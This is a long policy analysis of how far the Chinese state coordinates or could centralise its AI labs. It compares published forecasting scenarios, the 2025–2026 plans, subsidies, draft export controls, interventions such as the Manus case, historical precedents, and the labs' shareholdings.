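In the staged release, Zhipu notices the danger and takes a plan to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Ministries and state-owned companies such as State Grid use the model to fix their own systems, while the Ministry of State Security looks for weaknesses to exploit abroad. No official wants to be responsible for releasing the model, so the tests drag on. Other Chinese labs have roughly similar models by the time Chinese companies in general get access.

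In the secret-model story, a new rule requires developers to report major updates and give the government exclusive access. The security services keep the full version of GLM 6, and the public gets a weakened one. The state also "persuades" other developers to sign over compute to Zhipu, including chips they use in Southeast Asia. The labs stay separate, but Zhipu gains much of what a merger would have given it, and its competitors progress slowly.

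Four members of ChinaTalk's staff estimated how likely each story was:

| | Open release | Staged release | Secret model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

Jordan thinks Xi Jinping learned from the crackdown on technology companies that the state can't be relied on for breakthroughs. Jordan expects tighter rules and small state shareholdings. Aqib gives more weight to an open release because Moonshot released Kimi K3, a powerful open model, apparently without close scrutiny. Lily points out that everyone with the expertise to advise the government on AI also has a stake in the industry.

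Irene cites China's history of secret projects, including its nuclear weapons programme and the hidden industrial cities of the Mao era. She thinks a model would be easier to hide than a factory, because outsiders can't tell from satellite images which chips a data centre contains or how heavily it uses them. The researchers would be harder to hide, since there are few of them and they know each other, so in her version the state partly absorbs an existing lab instead of building a new one.

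These are guesses by four colleagues. All four think Chinese officials could restrict a model if they wanted to, but they disagree about whether officials would see it as a security risk, an intelligence asset or a commercial success. In the staged release, the state gets the best Chinese model while companies continue to compete, so a forecaster can expect Beijing to take AI security seriously without expecting the companies to merge.

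### How China keeps up with American models

Aschenbrenner thought China could compete by building and stealing more. In a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total, and Huawei's chips showed that China could make usable AI processors without the most advanced factories. He therefore thought China could end up with more compute than the United States if it mobilised and American construction stalled.

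He was most worried about research secrets. Better algorithms let a developer get more out of the same chips, and he thought the labs protected theirs so poorly that China would get the crucial ones within one or two years. Theft of weights would become more important later, once a model could do AI research by itself. He wanted the United States to have a lead of a year or two instead of a month or two, so that it could slow down for safety if necessary.

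In CFG's "Arms race", Chinese spies steal the weights of several recent models in 2027 with the help of an employee who has worked at the American company for two years. China has fully caught up by June. Like DeepCent in *AI 2027*, it then falls somewhat behind again, in this case because it has weaker infrastructure and lacks the American researchers' practical know-how.

Anthropic describes two futures, neither of which involves stolen model weights. Chinese labs stay close to American ones by using smuggled American chips, renting American chips in foreign data centres and distilling American models. They also use American models to speed up their own research. Anthropic expects transformative AI, which it compares to a "country of geniuses in a data center", to have arrived by 2028. It believes the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington cuts off these routes,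 but that Chinese models will be only a few months behind if it doesn't.

In its introduction, Anthropic goes further and describes China "even overtaking America" if Washington fails to act. But in the scenario itself, Chinese models are still slightly weaker than American ones, and China gains its advantage by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply.

Anthropic bases its case for the longer lead mostly on compute. It cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study that estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if export controls became stricter. Anthropic expects the advantage to grow because more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. It doesn't show how these ratios translate into a lead of 12 to 24 months, and it says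 the current American lead is "at least several months".

If Chinese labs depend this heavily on American chips and models, slowing the American labs would also slow the Chinese ones. Anthropic's paper instead proposes stopping China from benefiting from American progress.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, because it sells access to Claude and competes with cheaper Chinese models. Stricter chip controls would limit what its Chinese competitors can train and run, action against distillation would protect its products, and government support for American AI exports would help it find customers. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology companies have used competition with China to argue against regulation at home. In 2018, for instance, Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate that restricting facial recognition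 would leave the United States behind China.

Anthropic is arguing for more government action, which is a reason to doubt its claims. But some of its evidence comes from others, including a criminal case over $2.5 billion worth of servers that prosecutors say went to China illegally. There is more reason to doubt its estimate of what the policies would achieve, because the company can publish that estimate without anyone outside agreeing with it.

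### Ding's objections to Anthropic

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticised Anthropic's paper about two weeks after it appeared. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter, challenges seven assumptions:

| Anthropic's position | Ding's objection |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI will have arrived by 2028, so decisions made now are crucial. | People in the field have predicted such AI in two years' time since at least 2017. If its effects take a decade or more, China has time to develop its own chips, and export controls look less attractive. |
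| A regime can put a new military AI capability into use "in weeks, not years". | Electricity took decades to change armed forces, mostly through communication, transport and logistics. |
| With models almost as good as American ones, China could gain an advantage by adopting them faster. | Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. China also lags in sharing technology between civilian and military users. |
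| Either democracies set the rules for AI or authoritarian regimes do. | A China that keeps pace in AI will not necessarily spread repression. The two industries are also intertwined: the American company Perplexity offers its subscribers a Kimi model. |
| The Party would have had first access to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. | This has "some validity", because China has rules on reporting software vulnerabilities. But it's unclear whom they cover, and AI may not help attackers more than defenders. |
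| Chinese labs rely on large-scale distillation of American models. | Broad action against distillation could hurt American developers. Anthropic, which paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, is a poor messenger. |
| A close race discourages responsible development. | A large American lead may not be safer, and stricter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate with China. |

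Most of these objections concern what would happen after China caught up. Ding doesn't dispute that Chinese labs are several months behind, that there are several of them, or that they distill American models. Even if he is right on every point, the gap could be as small as Anthropic fears, but that would matter less in 2028 because armies and businesses would need years to make use of the models.

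His doubts about timing are less convincing. He asks why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted transformative AI for 2026 or 2027 in an earlier essay, while the new paper gives 2028. But the paper says Anthropic expects such systems "to have arrived" by 2028, which is compatible with the earlier dates. Some earlier predictions gave dates that were too early, which is a reason for caution but doesn't show that the next prediction will be wrong in the same way.

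A reader who admired Ding's book on how technologies spread commented on the article that Ding had not taken rapid improvement seriously. The reader argued that if AI starts to speed up its own development, capabilities could grow massively in a short time. Ding does mention this possibility, but gives as a counterexample an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a while, they had to spend every Friday cleaning up after the AI.

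The example shows why a large company or an army would need time to adapt. It is weaker evidence about an AI lab, which has fewer people to reorganise and can use a new model in its own research on the first day. Ding's historical cases are therefore more useful for judging Anthropic's claims about the military and the economy than for judging how quickly one lab could pull ahead of another.

### An agreement that Beijing would have to enforce

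In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the proposal as slower research, more transparency from the labs and more companies and countries sharing power over AI.

The story assumes that the US government makes good decisions, while other countries pursue their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team thinks China would agree because its leaders also fear disruption and loss of control over AI. The team also believes that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement for it.

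The two governments don't trust each other, so the plan has to work even if both try to cheat. It has three main steps:

1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips. Designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and manufacturers such as TSMC and SMIC, may deliver only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries check that they comply.
2. The governments trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres. The team estimates that they could find 98.5% of them.
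3. The chips go to licensed data centres, where each side can inspect what the other is running. The monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop.

Existing companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, continue to train and sell models at these sites. The two governments set a limit on how capable the models may be and raise it together. China therefore doesn't need to merge the companies or own them, but officials have to know where almost every AI chip is and be able to stop any company from exceeding the limit. This requires more detailed control than CFG's "Take-off", where the president arranges a single alliance and leaves the work to the companies.

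The remaining 1.5% of chips would leave room for a secret project. In the branch of the story where China runs one, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The team calculates that a project of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the co-authors, ranks a breakdown of the agreement as a greater risk than a covert project.

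Outside critics also focus on politics. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that individual authors give the plan a 3% to 15% chance of happening. They also estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. His main objection is that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs.

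The plan also needs more than Beijing's power over its companies, because a government that can order Huawei to stop selling chips to a customer may still refuse to let American inspectors into Huawei's factories. *Local detours on a narrow path* makes a similar criticism of an earlier treaty proposal, *A Narrow Path*, arguing that it is unrealistic about how one-party systems work. Alexander's argument that China would welcome a tie explains why its leaders might sign, but not why the officials and companies below them would report their chips honestly.

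A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that private companies would survive. The reader argues that a government would take over the labs if it believed superintelligence was close and dangerous, and would have no reason to make the deal if it didn't. The comment is about the United States, but the argument applies at least as well to China.

### The scenarios side by side

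Dates alone are not enough to make these claims checkable. CFG dates its events but gives no probabilities, so readers can learn little about its judgement from a wrong date. In ChinaTalk's secret-model story, the public may never learn that the model exists, as Irene admits. Anthropic's forecast of the gap is easier to check, but only once someone decides which models and tests to compare. The expected lag in the table is the gap between the best American and Chinese models.

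| Scenario | Chinese projects | State coordination | Route to American capabilities | Expected lag | Can it be checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | One main project | Merger under state command | Stolen weights | Two months in October 2027 | Yes, though a theft could stay secret |
| *Situational Awareness* | Treated as one | National mobilisation | Stolen algorithms and weights | Months, or none, if security stays weak | Partly: power and chips are visible, leaks often aren't |
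| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Treated as one | Enough to stop a dangerous project | Argument doesn't depend on one | Close enough for each side to fear the other | Hardly: successful deterrence leaves no event to observe |
| CFG, "Arms race" | One consortium | Merger | Stolen weights | None in June 2027, then growing | Partly: dated, but without probabilities |
| CFG, "Take-off" | One champion and smaller competitors | State-arranged access to compute | Mostly its own research | A few months at the end of 2025 | Partly, for the same reason |
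| CFG, "Big AI" | Several | Funding | Too few chips to keep up | More than a year by early 2027 | Yes, with an agreed measure of the gap |
| Anthropic, stricter controls | Several | Party "control", not defined | Largely closed | 12 to 24 months in 2028 | Yes, with an agreed measure |
| Anthropic, no new controls | Several | Party "control", not defined | Smuggled or rented chips, distillation | A few months in 2028 | Yes, with an agreed measure |
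| ChinaTalk, open release | Several | Licensing of later models | Distillation, according to Washington | Roughly half a year behind Mythos | Yes: anyone can download the weights |
| ChinaTalk, staged release | Several | State decides who gets access | Own development | Widens during the tests | Mostly, through announcements and releases |
| ChinaTalk, secret model | One favoured lab, others weakened | Pressure to hand over compute | Own development | Unknown to outsiders | Hardly |
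| *AI 2040* | Several, under inspection | Licensing and control of nearly all chips | Models available to everyone | None allowed under the agreement | A treaty would be visible, hidden chips might not be |

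## Official plans, rules and orders on state coordination

The scenarios assume anything from subsidies to a merger of AI laboratories under state command. Chinese ministries publish many of their plans and rules for AI, and journalists have reported some of officials' private instructions to companies. By late 2026, officials had set goals, paid companies to pursue them and tightened controls on technology leaving the country. None of the measures described here merges the laboratories or requires them to share their resources.

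### The national plans

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its AI Plus plan in August 2025. The plan sets targets of 70% "deep integration" of AI with six key areas by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an essay on Chinese industrial policy. The areas include science, manufacturing and government administration. The plan does not mention the United States or competition. China could meet these targets without a frontier model, because they concern how widely people use AI, not how capable it is.

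In January 2026 the industry ministry and eight other agencies issued a plan for AI in factories. They want manufacturers to use three to five general-purpose industrial models and 1,000 industrial agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) by 2027. American Affairs treats such numbers as signs of the central government's priorities, since local officials decide the details.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress approved in March 2026, sets priorities up to 2030. Martin Chorzempa, an economist, counted 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the 2021 plan. His count appears in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of comments by specialists. (American Affairs finds a smaller increase, of nearly five times.)

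The plan gives AI a much larger role, but it also gives companies more say. Ben Murphy, who translates Chinese policy documents at Georgetown University, notes in the same forum that a whole chapter deals with the "mainstay status" of companies in innovation. Leading companies are to have "greater autonomy" over technical approaches, partners and spending on state-funded projects. Murphy thinks officials worry that too many Chinese breakthroughs happen in state universities and institutes that don't know how to turn them into products. Moving researchers from private labs into a state collective, as the government does in *AI 2027*, would make that problem worse. The Wire China describes a similar direction in an April 2025 law that promises private companies stronger rights, but says the reforms are at an early stage.

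The National Unified Computing Power Network is the part of the plan closest to pooled compute. It grew out of a programme begun in 2022 that planned eight computing hubs and ten data-centre clusters, mostly to serve coastal cities from western provinces with cheap power. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, explains in DigiChina's forum that the network sends jobs to data centres with spare capacity. A start-up in Shanghai could use it to train a model in Inner Mongolia, but the network doesn't take chips from ByteDance and give them to DeepSeek. The fictional CDZ in *AI 2027*, by contrast, serves a single developer.

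The network might still make allocation easier later. Officials who run the scheduling platforms could learn which chips are idle, and in a shortage they could decide whose jobs run first. The plan also includes national collections of AI training data and, more tentatively, "ultra-large" computing clusters. Such a cluster could serve a single national project, or its operator could rent the chips to many companies.

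### Money with conditions

The state puts pressure on companies mainly through financial incentives. The central government set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), and provinces usually have to contribute their own money to benefit from it. Cities compete to attract companies by offering compute vouchers, which typically cover 30% to 60% of the cost of renting processing power.

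Some of these payments favour particular choices. American Affairs reports that Beijing's city government refunds 40% of the cost of Chinese compute but only 30% of the cost of foreign compute. Hangzhou pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for a product used in manufacturing or heavy industry. The Ministry of Finance has also proposed that public bodies treat Chinese products as 20% cheaper than their actual price when comparing bids.

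Charles Sun, a researcher at Yale, argues in DigiChina's forum that companies follow such incentives before anyone orders them to. Zhipu, for example, adapted its GLM models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before the plan was final because public-sector customers expected it. He says the state "is not directing firms to build specific models or adopt particular chips". That was a fair description of the subsidies in March 2026, but officials have been more directive about Nvidia chips.

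### Reviews before release

Chinese regulators review AI models before their public release, according to Graylin in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Developers must also register certain information about their algorithms and data. In 2026 the government began to ban romantic chatbots for users under 18 and to require a reminder every two hours that the user is talking to a machine, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), an article on the export controls in the magazine Nanfengchuang.

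These rules let a regulator delay a product or require changes to its answers. They don't determine which model a company trains next or how many chips it gets, and a company can use a model internally while it waits for permission to release it.

### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) invited comments until 15 November. The ministries would ban exports of 14 of the technologies and restrict exports of the other 26, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

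A large model falls into the restricted group if it meets any one of these conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 calculations. A company with 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful calculations per second, would need a little over three months.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.
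- Its developer trained it on what Chinese law calls "important data", whatever the model's size.

The ministries would ban exports of models trained on "core data", a narrower and more sensitive category. They would also ban exports of high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

For a restricted model, the treatment depends on how the company offers it abroad. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, give the commerce ministry's explanation:

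| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an app, a website or a programming interface | No licence needed |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | No licence needed |
| Installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Simplified, largely automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
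| Publishes the weights of a new model | Simplified, largely automatic licence |
| Has already published the weights | Outside the controls |

Rong applies the rules to real models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. The open versions of the first two are already public and therefore exempt, but ERNIE 5.0 is closed and would need a licence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but counts as one of the world's ten best models. It is also exempt because its weights are public.

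Open releases therefore remain legal and get favourable treatment, but a company would have to tell the ministry before publishing a restricted model. If officials stopped granting these licences automatically, they could keep a model in China without owning or merging any laboratory. ChinaTalk's fictional stories about GLM 6 depend on whether officials would use such a power.

The thresholds for agents are unusually detailed. One covers systems that can break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in planning and 90% success on the individual steps. Another covers systems in which at least 60 agents work together. Rong expects the rules to affect agent software from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu if the companies transfer it abroad. He also thinks the rules on real-time decisions could cover the technology behind Tencent's and NetEase's game-playing AI, because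 the AI beats more than 90% of human players.

The draft also covers chip designs and the technology for running clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips. Huawei could still sell finished chips abroad but would need a licence to sell the designs. A company supplying a complete 10,000-chip data centre to a customer in the Middle East would also need a licence.

### How the controls came about

The commerce ministry had been discussing limits with companies for months. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) dates the first closed meetings to June and lists Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu among the participants. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the best future models inside China. Trivium China's 22 July briefing, *China is still mulling model controls* (2026), describes the ministry as leading the talks. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter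 grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report that officials also considered limiting foreign access to unreleased models.

The October draft is much milder than the strictest option. A commerce ministry spokesperson said in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that the ministries had listened to the main companies before drafting it. The companies therefore had a chance to argue for exceptions, and the exceptions in the draft match how they earn money abroad. The published text doesn't show whether their arguments made the draft milder.

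One part of the system took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register any export of a listed technology beforehand, even if the deal was already under way. They must identify the foreign recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price. The duty also applies when a foreign owner takes control of the technology. According to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process by 22 October and could license their models abroad and publish them. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reports that neither company immediately responded to questions.

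### Orders to individual companies

Officials have intervened most directly in purchases of Nvidia chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, a chip designed for the Chinese market. When the US government later allowed sales of the more powerful H200, the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying it. Graylin, a technology executive, cites remarks by the US commerce secretary that suggest Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by the spring of 2026. US licensing rules also applied, so a lack of sales wouldn't prove that Chinese officials refused every request.

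Officials would be using an approval rule to allocate chips if they let one lab buy what they denied its competitors, but Graylin describes no such preference. He concludes that Beijing is slowing down its own labs, which makes more sense if officials mainly want to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers than if they are racing to build the most capable model. The government has also pressed some leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips before releasing them.

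Less is publicly known about limits on travel. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that the travellers would reveal secrets or that the American government would detain them. Such an instruction makes it harder for foreign companies to recruit Chinese researchers, but the researchers still choose which Chinese company to work for.

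The best-documented intervention concerns Manus, a Chinese start-up whose AI agent attracted worldwide attention in the spring of 2025. That summer, Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. In December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Several Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission's foreign investment review office prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

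After Manus moved to Singapore, the Chinese state still stopped a foreign buyer from acquiring it, but did not take over the company itself. Rong argues that the case helped bring about the export controls, and a company that sold itself in the same way today would have to register the transfer first. State Council rules on investment abroad, in force since 1 July 2026, apply to companies that move their people and shares out of the country.

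### Where the measures fall on the scale

| Measure | Date | Degree of state coordination |
|---|---|---|
| AI Plus targets | August 2025 | Guidance |
| 15th Five-Year Plan | March 2026 | Guidance and funding |
| Investment fund, vouchers and procurement rules | 2023 onwards | Funding |
| National computing network | 2022 onwards | Funding, with some potential for allocation |
| Pressure to adapt models to Chinese chips | By spring 2026 | Guidance |
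| Advice against travel to the United States | Early 2025 | Guidance |
| Approval of Nvidia purchases | By spring 2026 | Between guidance and allocation |
| Review of models before release | In force | Off the scale: controls release, not development |
| Ban on the sale of Manus | April 2026 | Off the scale: blocks a foreign owner |
| Draft export controls | October 2026 | Off the scale: controls transfers abroad |

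None of these measures forces laboratories to share resources or merge, and none of the 2026 orders requires them to pool their chips, data or researchers. According to the Center for China Analysis's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, but partial state ownership alone counts only as funding.

Three of the most forceful measures do not fit the scale, because they tighten Beijing's control over who may own, buy or install Chinese AI without taking over decisions about what the labs build. A forecaster who counts the export controls as a step towards nationalisation is confusing these two powers. The controls could still make a later merger easier, because the ministry will know more about each company's technology and foreign partners, and researchers will find it harder to leave with what they have built.

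### Is Beijing pursuing artificial general intelligence?

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China does. The journalist Garrison Lovely replied that month in an article, "China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race", that he had found no substantive evidence that China was racing towards AGI.

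According to Transformer, many people in Washington believed by then that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Anyone who believed all three had a reason to hurry even if China hadn't started. The commission's recommendation is therefore good evidence of how some Americans saw the competition, but poor evidence of what Chinese leaders were doing.

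ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presented the dispute in 2025 as a conversation between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer's best argument was that DeepSeek's success had changed the mood in Beijing, with more high-level meetings, policy signals and investment. The Skeptic replied that the government treated AI as one of many important technologies and talked mostly about uses such as industrial automation. The Skeptic added that no senior policymaker had clearly shown a belief that AGI was near, that there was no central project to build it, and that Chinese labs had far less money than American ones. ChinaTalk judged the Skeptic's case stronger, especially on government policy.

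The national documents since then mostly support the Skeptic. Neither the AI Plus plan nor the government's annual work report for 2026 refers directly to AGI. The Five-Year Plan has one brief passage on the subject, which two contributors to DigiChina's forum read differently. Paul Triolo writes that the plan encourages companies to "explore" the development of AGI. Johanna Costigan translates the phrase as "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI". The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean a system with many uses, not necessarily one that matches human intelligence. Costigan notes that the goal is in the five-year document but not the one-year document, which suggests that officials don't consider it urgent.

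Chinese companies talk about AGI much more openly. In January 2026 Tsinghua University and Zhipu held a conference called AGI-Next, where the speakers included Zhipu's founder, Moonshot's chief executive and leading researchers from Alibaba and Tencent (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). The heads of Moonshot and Zhipu have called AGI their mission, and DeepSeek's founder says he wants to build it. The Center for China Analysis found that Chinese labs tend to define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and regard it as one long-term goal among several.

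American Affairs distinguishes three Chinese schools of thought on AI. Some developers expect to reach AGI by building larger language models, as many Americans do. Others think that AI has to learn from the physical world through robots and vehicles. The third view, perhaps the most influential, is that AI is like electricity and will most benefit those who find good uses for it. The government supports all three and hasn't committed to any one of them. According to American Affairs, there are also new reasons to think that Party officials take the possibility of superintelligence seriously.

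Graylin agrees that China is aiming mainly at adoption. He compares the United States to a hunter who pursues a stag alone while China collects hares. But a company can use the same chips and staff for both adoption and frontier research, and a government that wants AI in every factory also has reasons to want better models.

Events in 2026 weaken the Skeptic's case somewhat. AsiaOne reports that Anthropic's Mythos worried Beijing because of its hacking abilities and prompted Chinese companies to try to build their own versions. The October draft singles out the world's ten most capable models and restricts exports of AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. Officials evidently now regard the best models as a security matter, though they can do so without believing that AGI is near.

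The documents indicate that several Chinese laboratories are trying to build AGI, with some state money and no official objection, but that the state has not organised its AI policy around that goal. A forecaster who assumes a national AGI project, as *AI 2027* does, therefore has to explain why and when China's leaders would change this policy.

### How quickly Beijing has centralised before

Even if the leaders haven't ordered a merger, they might be able to carry one out quickly. China has concentrated resources on large projects before, with mixed results.

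The nuclear and satellite programme is the most encouraging precedent for state-led AI development. Chinese leaders decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1955. In late 1962 they created a special commission under Premier Zhou Enlai to coordinate the ministries involved, and China tested its first bomb less than two years later, in October 1964. A hydrogen bomb followed in 1967 and a satellite in 1970. The commission could give orders to scientists, factories and railways that the state already controlled, but a similar body for AI would have to deal with private companies that have customers, foreign investors and competing research plans.

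The chip industry shows the limits of money and political will. The government launched a national chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan and added a third round of 344 billion in 2024. Chinese factories have progressed a lot but still lack machines for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret state-led effort, with Huawei as a coordinator, had built a prototype after about six years. The prototype produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. In DigiChina's forum, Schaefer argues that advanced chipmaking is now an engineering problem that the state can do little more to speed up.

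The lithography project is also the closest precedent for the secret AI effort in some scenarios. It brought together companies and research institutes and stayed hidden from the public for years. However, it created something that no Chinese company could yet make, so its participants had less to lose by cooperating than AI developers would. An AI merger would break up about ten projects that already work.

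Beijing succeeded with electric vehicles without centralising the industry. It subsidised buyers for more than a decade and let private companies such as BYD compete with state-owned ones. In 2021 the industry minister said there were too many manufacturers and encouraged mergers, but more than a hundred brands were still on sale in 2024. Local governments protected their own producers, which provided jobs and tax revenue. Hangzhou would have similar reasons to resist if the central government wanted to move DeepSeek's researchers to another province.

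*Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) gives an older example of private initiative. In 1984 a group of engineers founded Stone, China's first private computer company, which soon overtook earlier state-led attempts to write software for typing Chinese characters. Ministries and state-owned companies were its first customers. But Bequelin also credits the state with a space station and 40,000 kilometres of high-speed railway in under sixteen years.

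Beijing can act much faster when it wants to stop something. Regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin in November 2020. The ministries took less than two weeks to open their investigation of Manus and about four months to ban the sale. Officials took roughly as long to get from the first reported meetings on the export controls to a draft that included an immediate duty to register.

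A formal merger could probably happen within months if the leadership insisted, because no Chinese company could openly refuse. Turning several competing teams into one productive laboratory would take longer, and Beijing did not do that with private competitors in any of the three programmes. In *AI 2027*, the merged project becomes effective in about a year, which is possible, but the precedents give little reason to think that speed is normal.

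### What official documents miss

Published plans are better evidence of what leaders want people to work towards than of what will happen. In DigiChina's forum, Murphy describes the Five-Year Plan as long on aspirations and short on specifics. For example, officials promise to give companies more scientific data from state projects but don't explain who will decide which companies get it. Local governments have also followed earlier plans too eagerly and built data centres with little regard for demand. Officials could probably claim to have met the AI Plus target of 70% "integration" by choosing a generous definition.

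China can also do more than its plans set out. It built far more solar power after 2021 than observers had expected from its climate plans. A cautious sentence about AGI in the plan for 2026 to 2030 therefore doesn't rule out a large AGI programme in 2028.

The government would be unlikely to announce a secret project. The public learned of the lithography effort from journalists, and the nuclear programme did not appear in the published economic plans. The absence of a published order is fairly good evidence against an open merger of well-known companies, which would need new managers, contracts and chip deliveries. It is much weaker evidence against a small classified team with a copy of one company's model.

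Officials often give informal instructions in meetings, so outsiders learn about them only if a participant talks to a journalist. Instructions that hurt a company or affect foreign suppliers such as Nvidia probably leak more often than those that companies welcome. A list of reported instructions may therefore make the state look more restrictive than it is.

Some observers have examined how Chinese media covered *AI 2027*. When the scenario appeared in April 2025, its website was accessible in China without special software. An article about it on two large news sites, Sina Finance and The Paper, included a timeline that left out every event involving China. Someone uploaded part of a podcast interview with two of the writers to the video site Bilibili, but the recording ended before the discussion of a race with China. A blogger on Tencent News did mention that the scenario has China waking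 up in mid-2026, and joked that China had woken up ahead of schedule.

These omissions are weak evidence of what officials think. Writers in China often avoid sensitive subjects without being told to, and a story in which Chinese AI helps overthrow the Party is sensitive. Most of the posts also had small audiences, so censors had little reason to act. If censors consistently blocked foreign AGI forecasts, that would be a stronger sign that the leadership had taken an interest, but it could reflect concern about the forecasts' politics rather than a plan to build AGI.

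## Company records on how Chinese labs are organised

In company records up to November 2026, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and ByteDance have different controlling owners and compete for customers and staff. State investors hold shares in several of them, and their stake in DeepSeek grew sharply in the autumn. Beijing has published no order to merge the AI laboratories, but even an unannounced merger would show up in company records. New owners would appear in the share registers, researchers would move to one employer, and the companies would stop undercutting each other's prices.

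Share registers and listing documents are good evidence of who is entitled to a company's profits and who can vote at its meetings, but they can't show whether a founder would refuse a request from the Party.

### State shareholdings in three start-ups

Chinese AI start-ups usually have two layers. A holding company abroad, often in the Cayman Islands, raises money from venture investors. A Chinese operating company beneath it employs the staff and holds the licences. Only the Chinese company has to file its share register in China, so most of WireScreen's percentages are for stakes in that company and may differ from a shareholder's stake in the whole group.

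WireScreen follows each shareholder back to its own owners. If a city owns 20% of a fund that owns 10% of a start-up, the city's share is 2%. The method matters most for Moonshot, whose Beijing company has 13 direct shareholders, none of them a government body. WireScreen traced 18.1% of the company to 18 government bodies behind those shareholders. The national pension fund has 7.4% and the State Council's asset commission 1.3%, so central bodies hold almost half of the state's share. The rest belongs to local governments, including Shenzhen (2.7%), Yangzhou (1%) and Shanghai (0.8%).

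These bodies can't simply pool their votes, because investors in a fund usually let its manager decide how to vote. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, also owns 51.8% of the Beijing company himself. Yangzhou's stake probably reflects the city's choice of funds more than its plans for Moonshot.

Zhipu and MiniMax had to publish more about their owners when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. According to Zhipu's prospectus, government bodies own 4.9% of the company and Tsinghua University, a public institution, owns another 3.5%. Eight shareholders who have agreed to act together control 30.2%. Tencent, Ant and the delivery company Meituan invested before the listing.

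MiniMax's listed company is still a holding company abroad, so its share register covers the whole group. The founder, Yan Junjie, had 72.1% of the votes at the time of the listing because his shares carry more votes than ordinary ones. His vehicles owned only 22.7% of the shares after MiniMax sold new ones in July. Alibaba is the largest outside shareholder, with 12.6%. WireScreen gives no state share for MiniMax.

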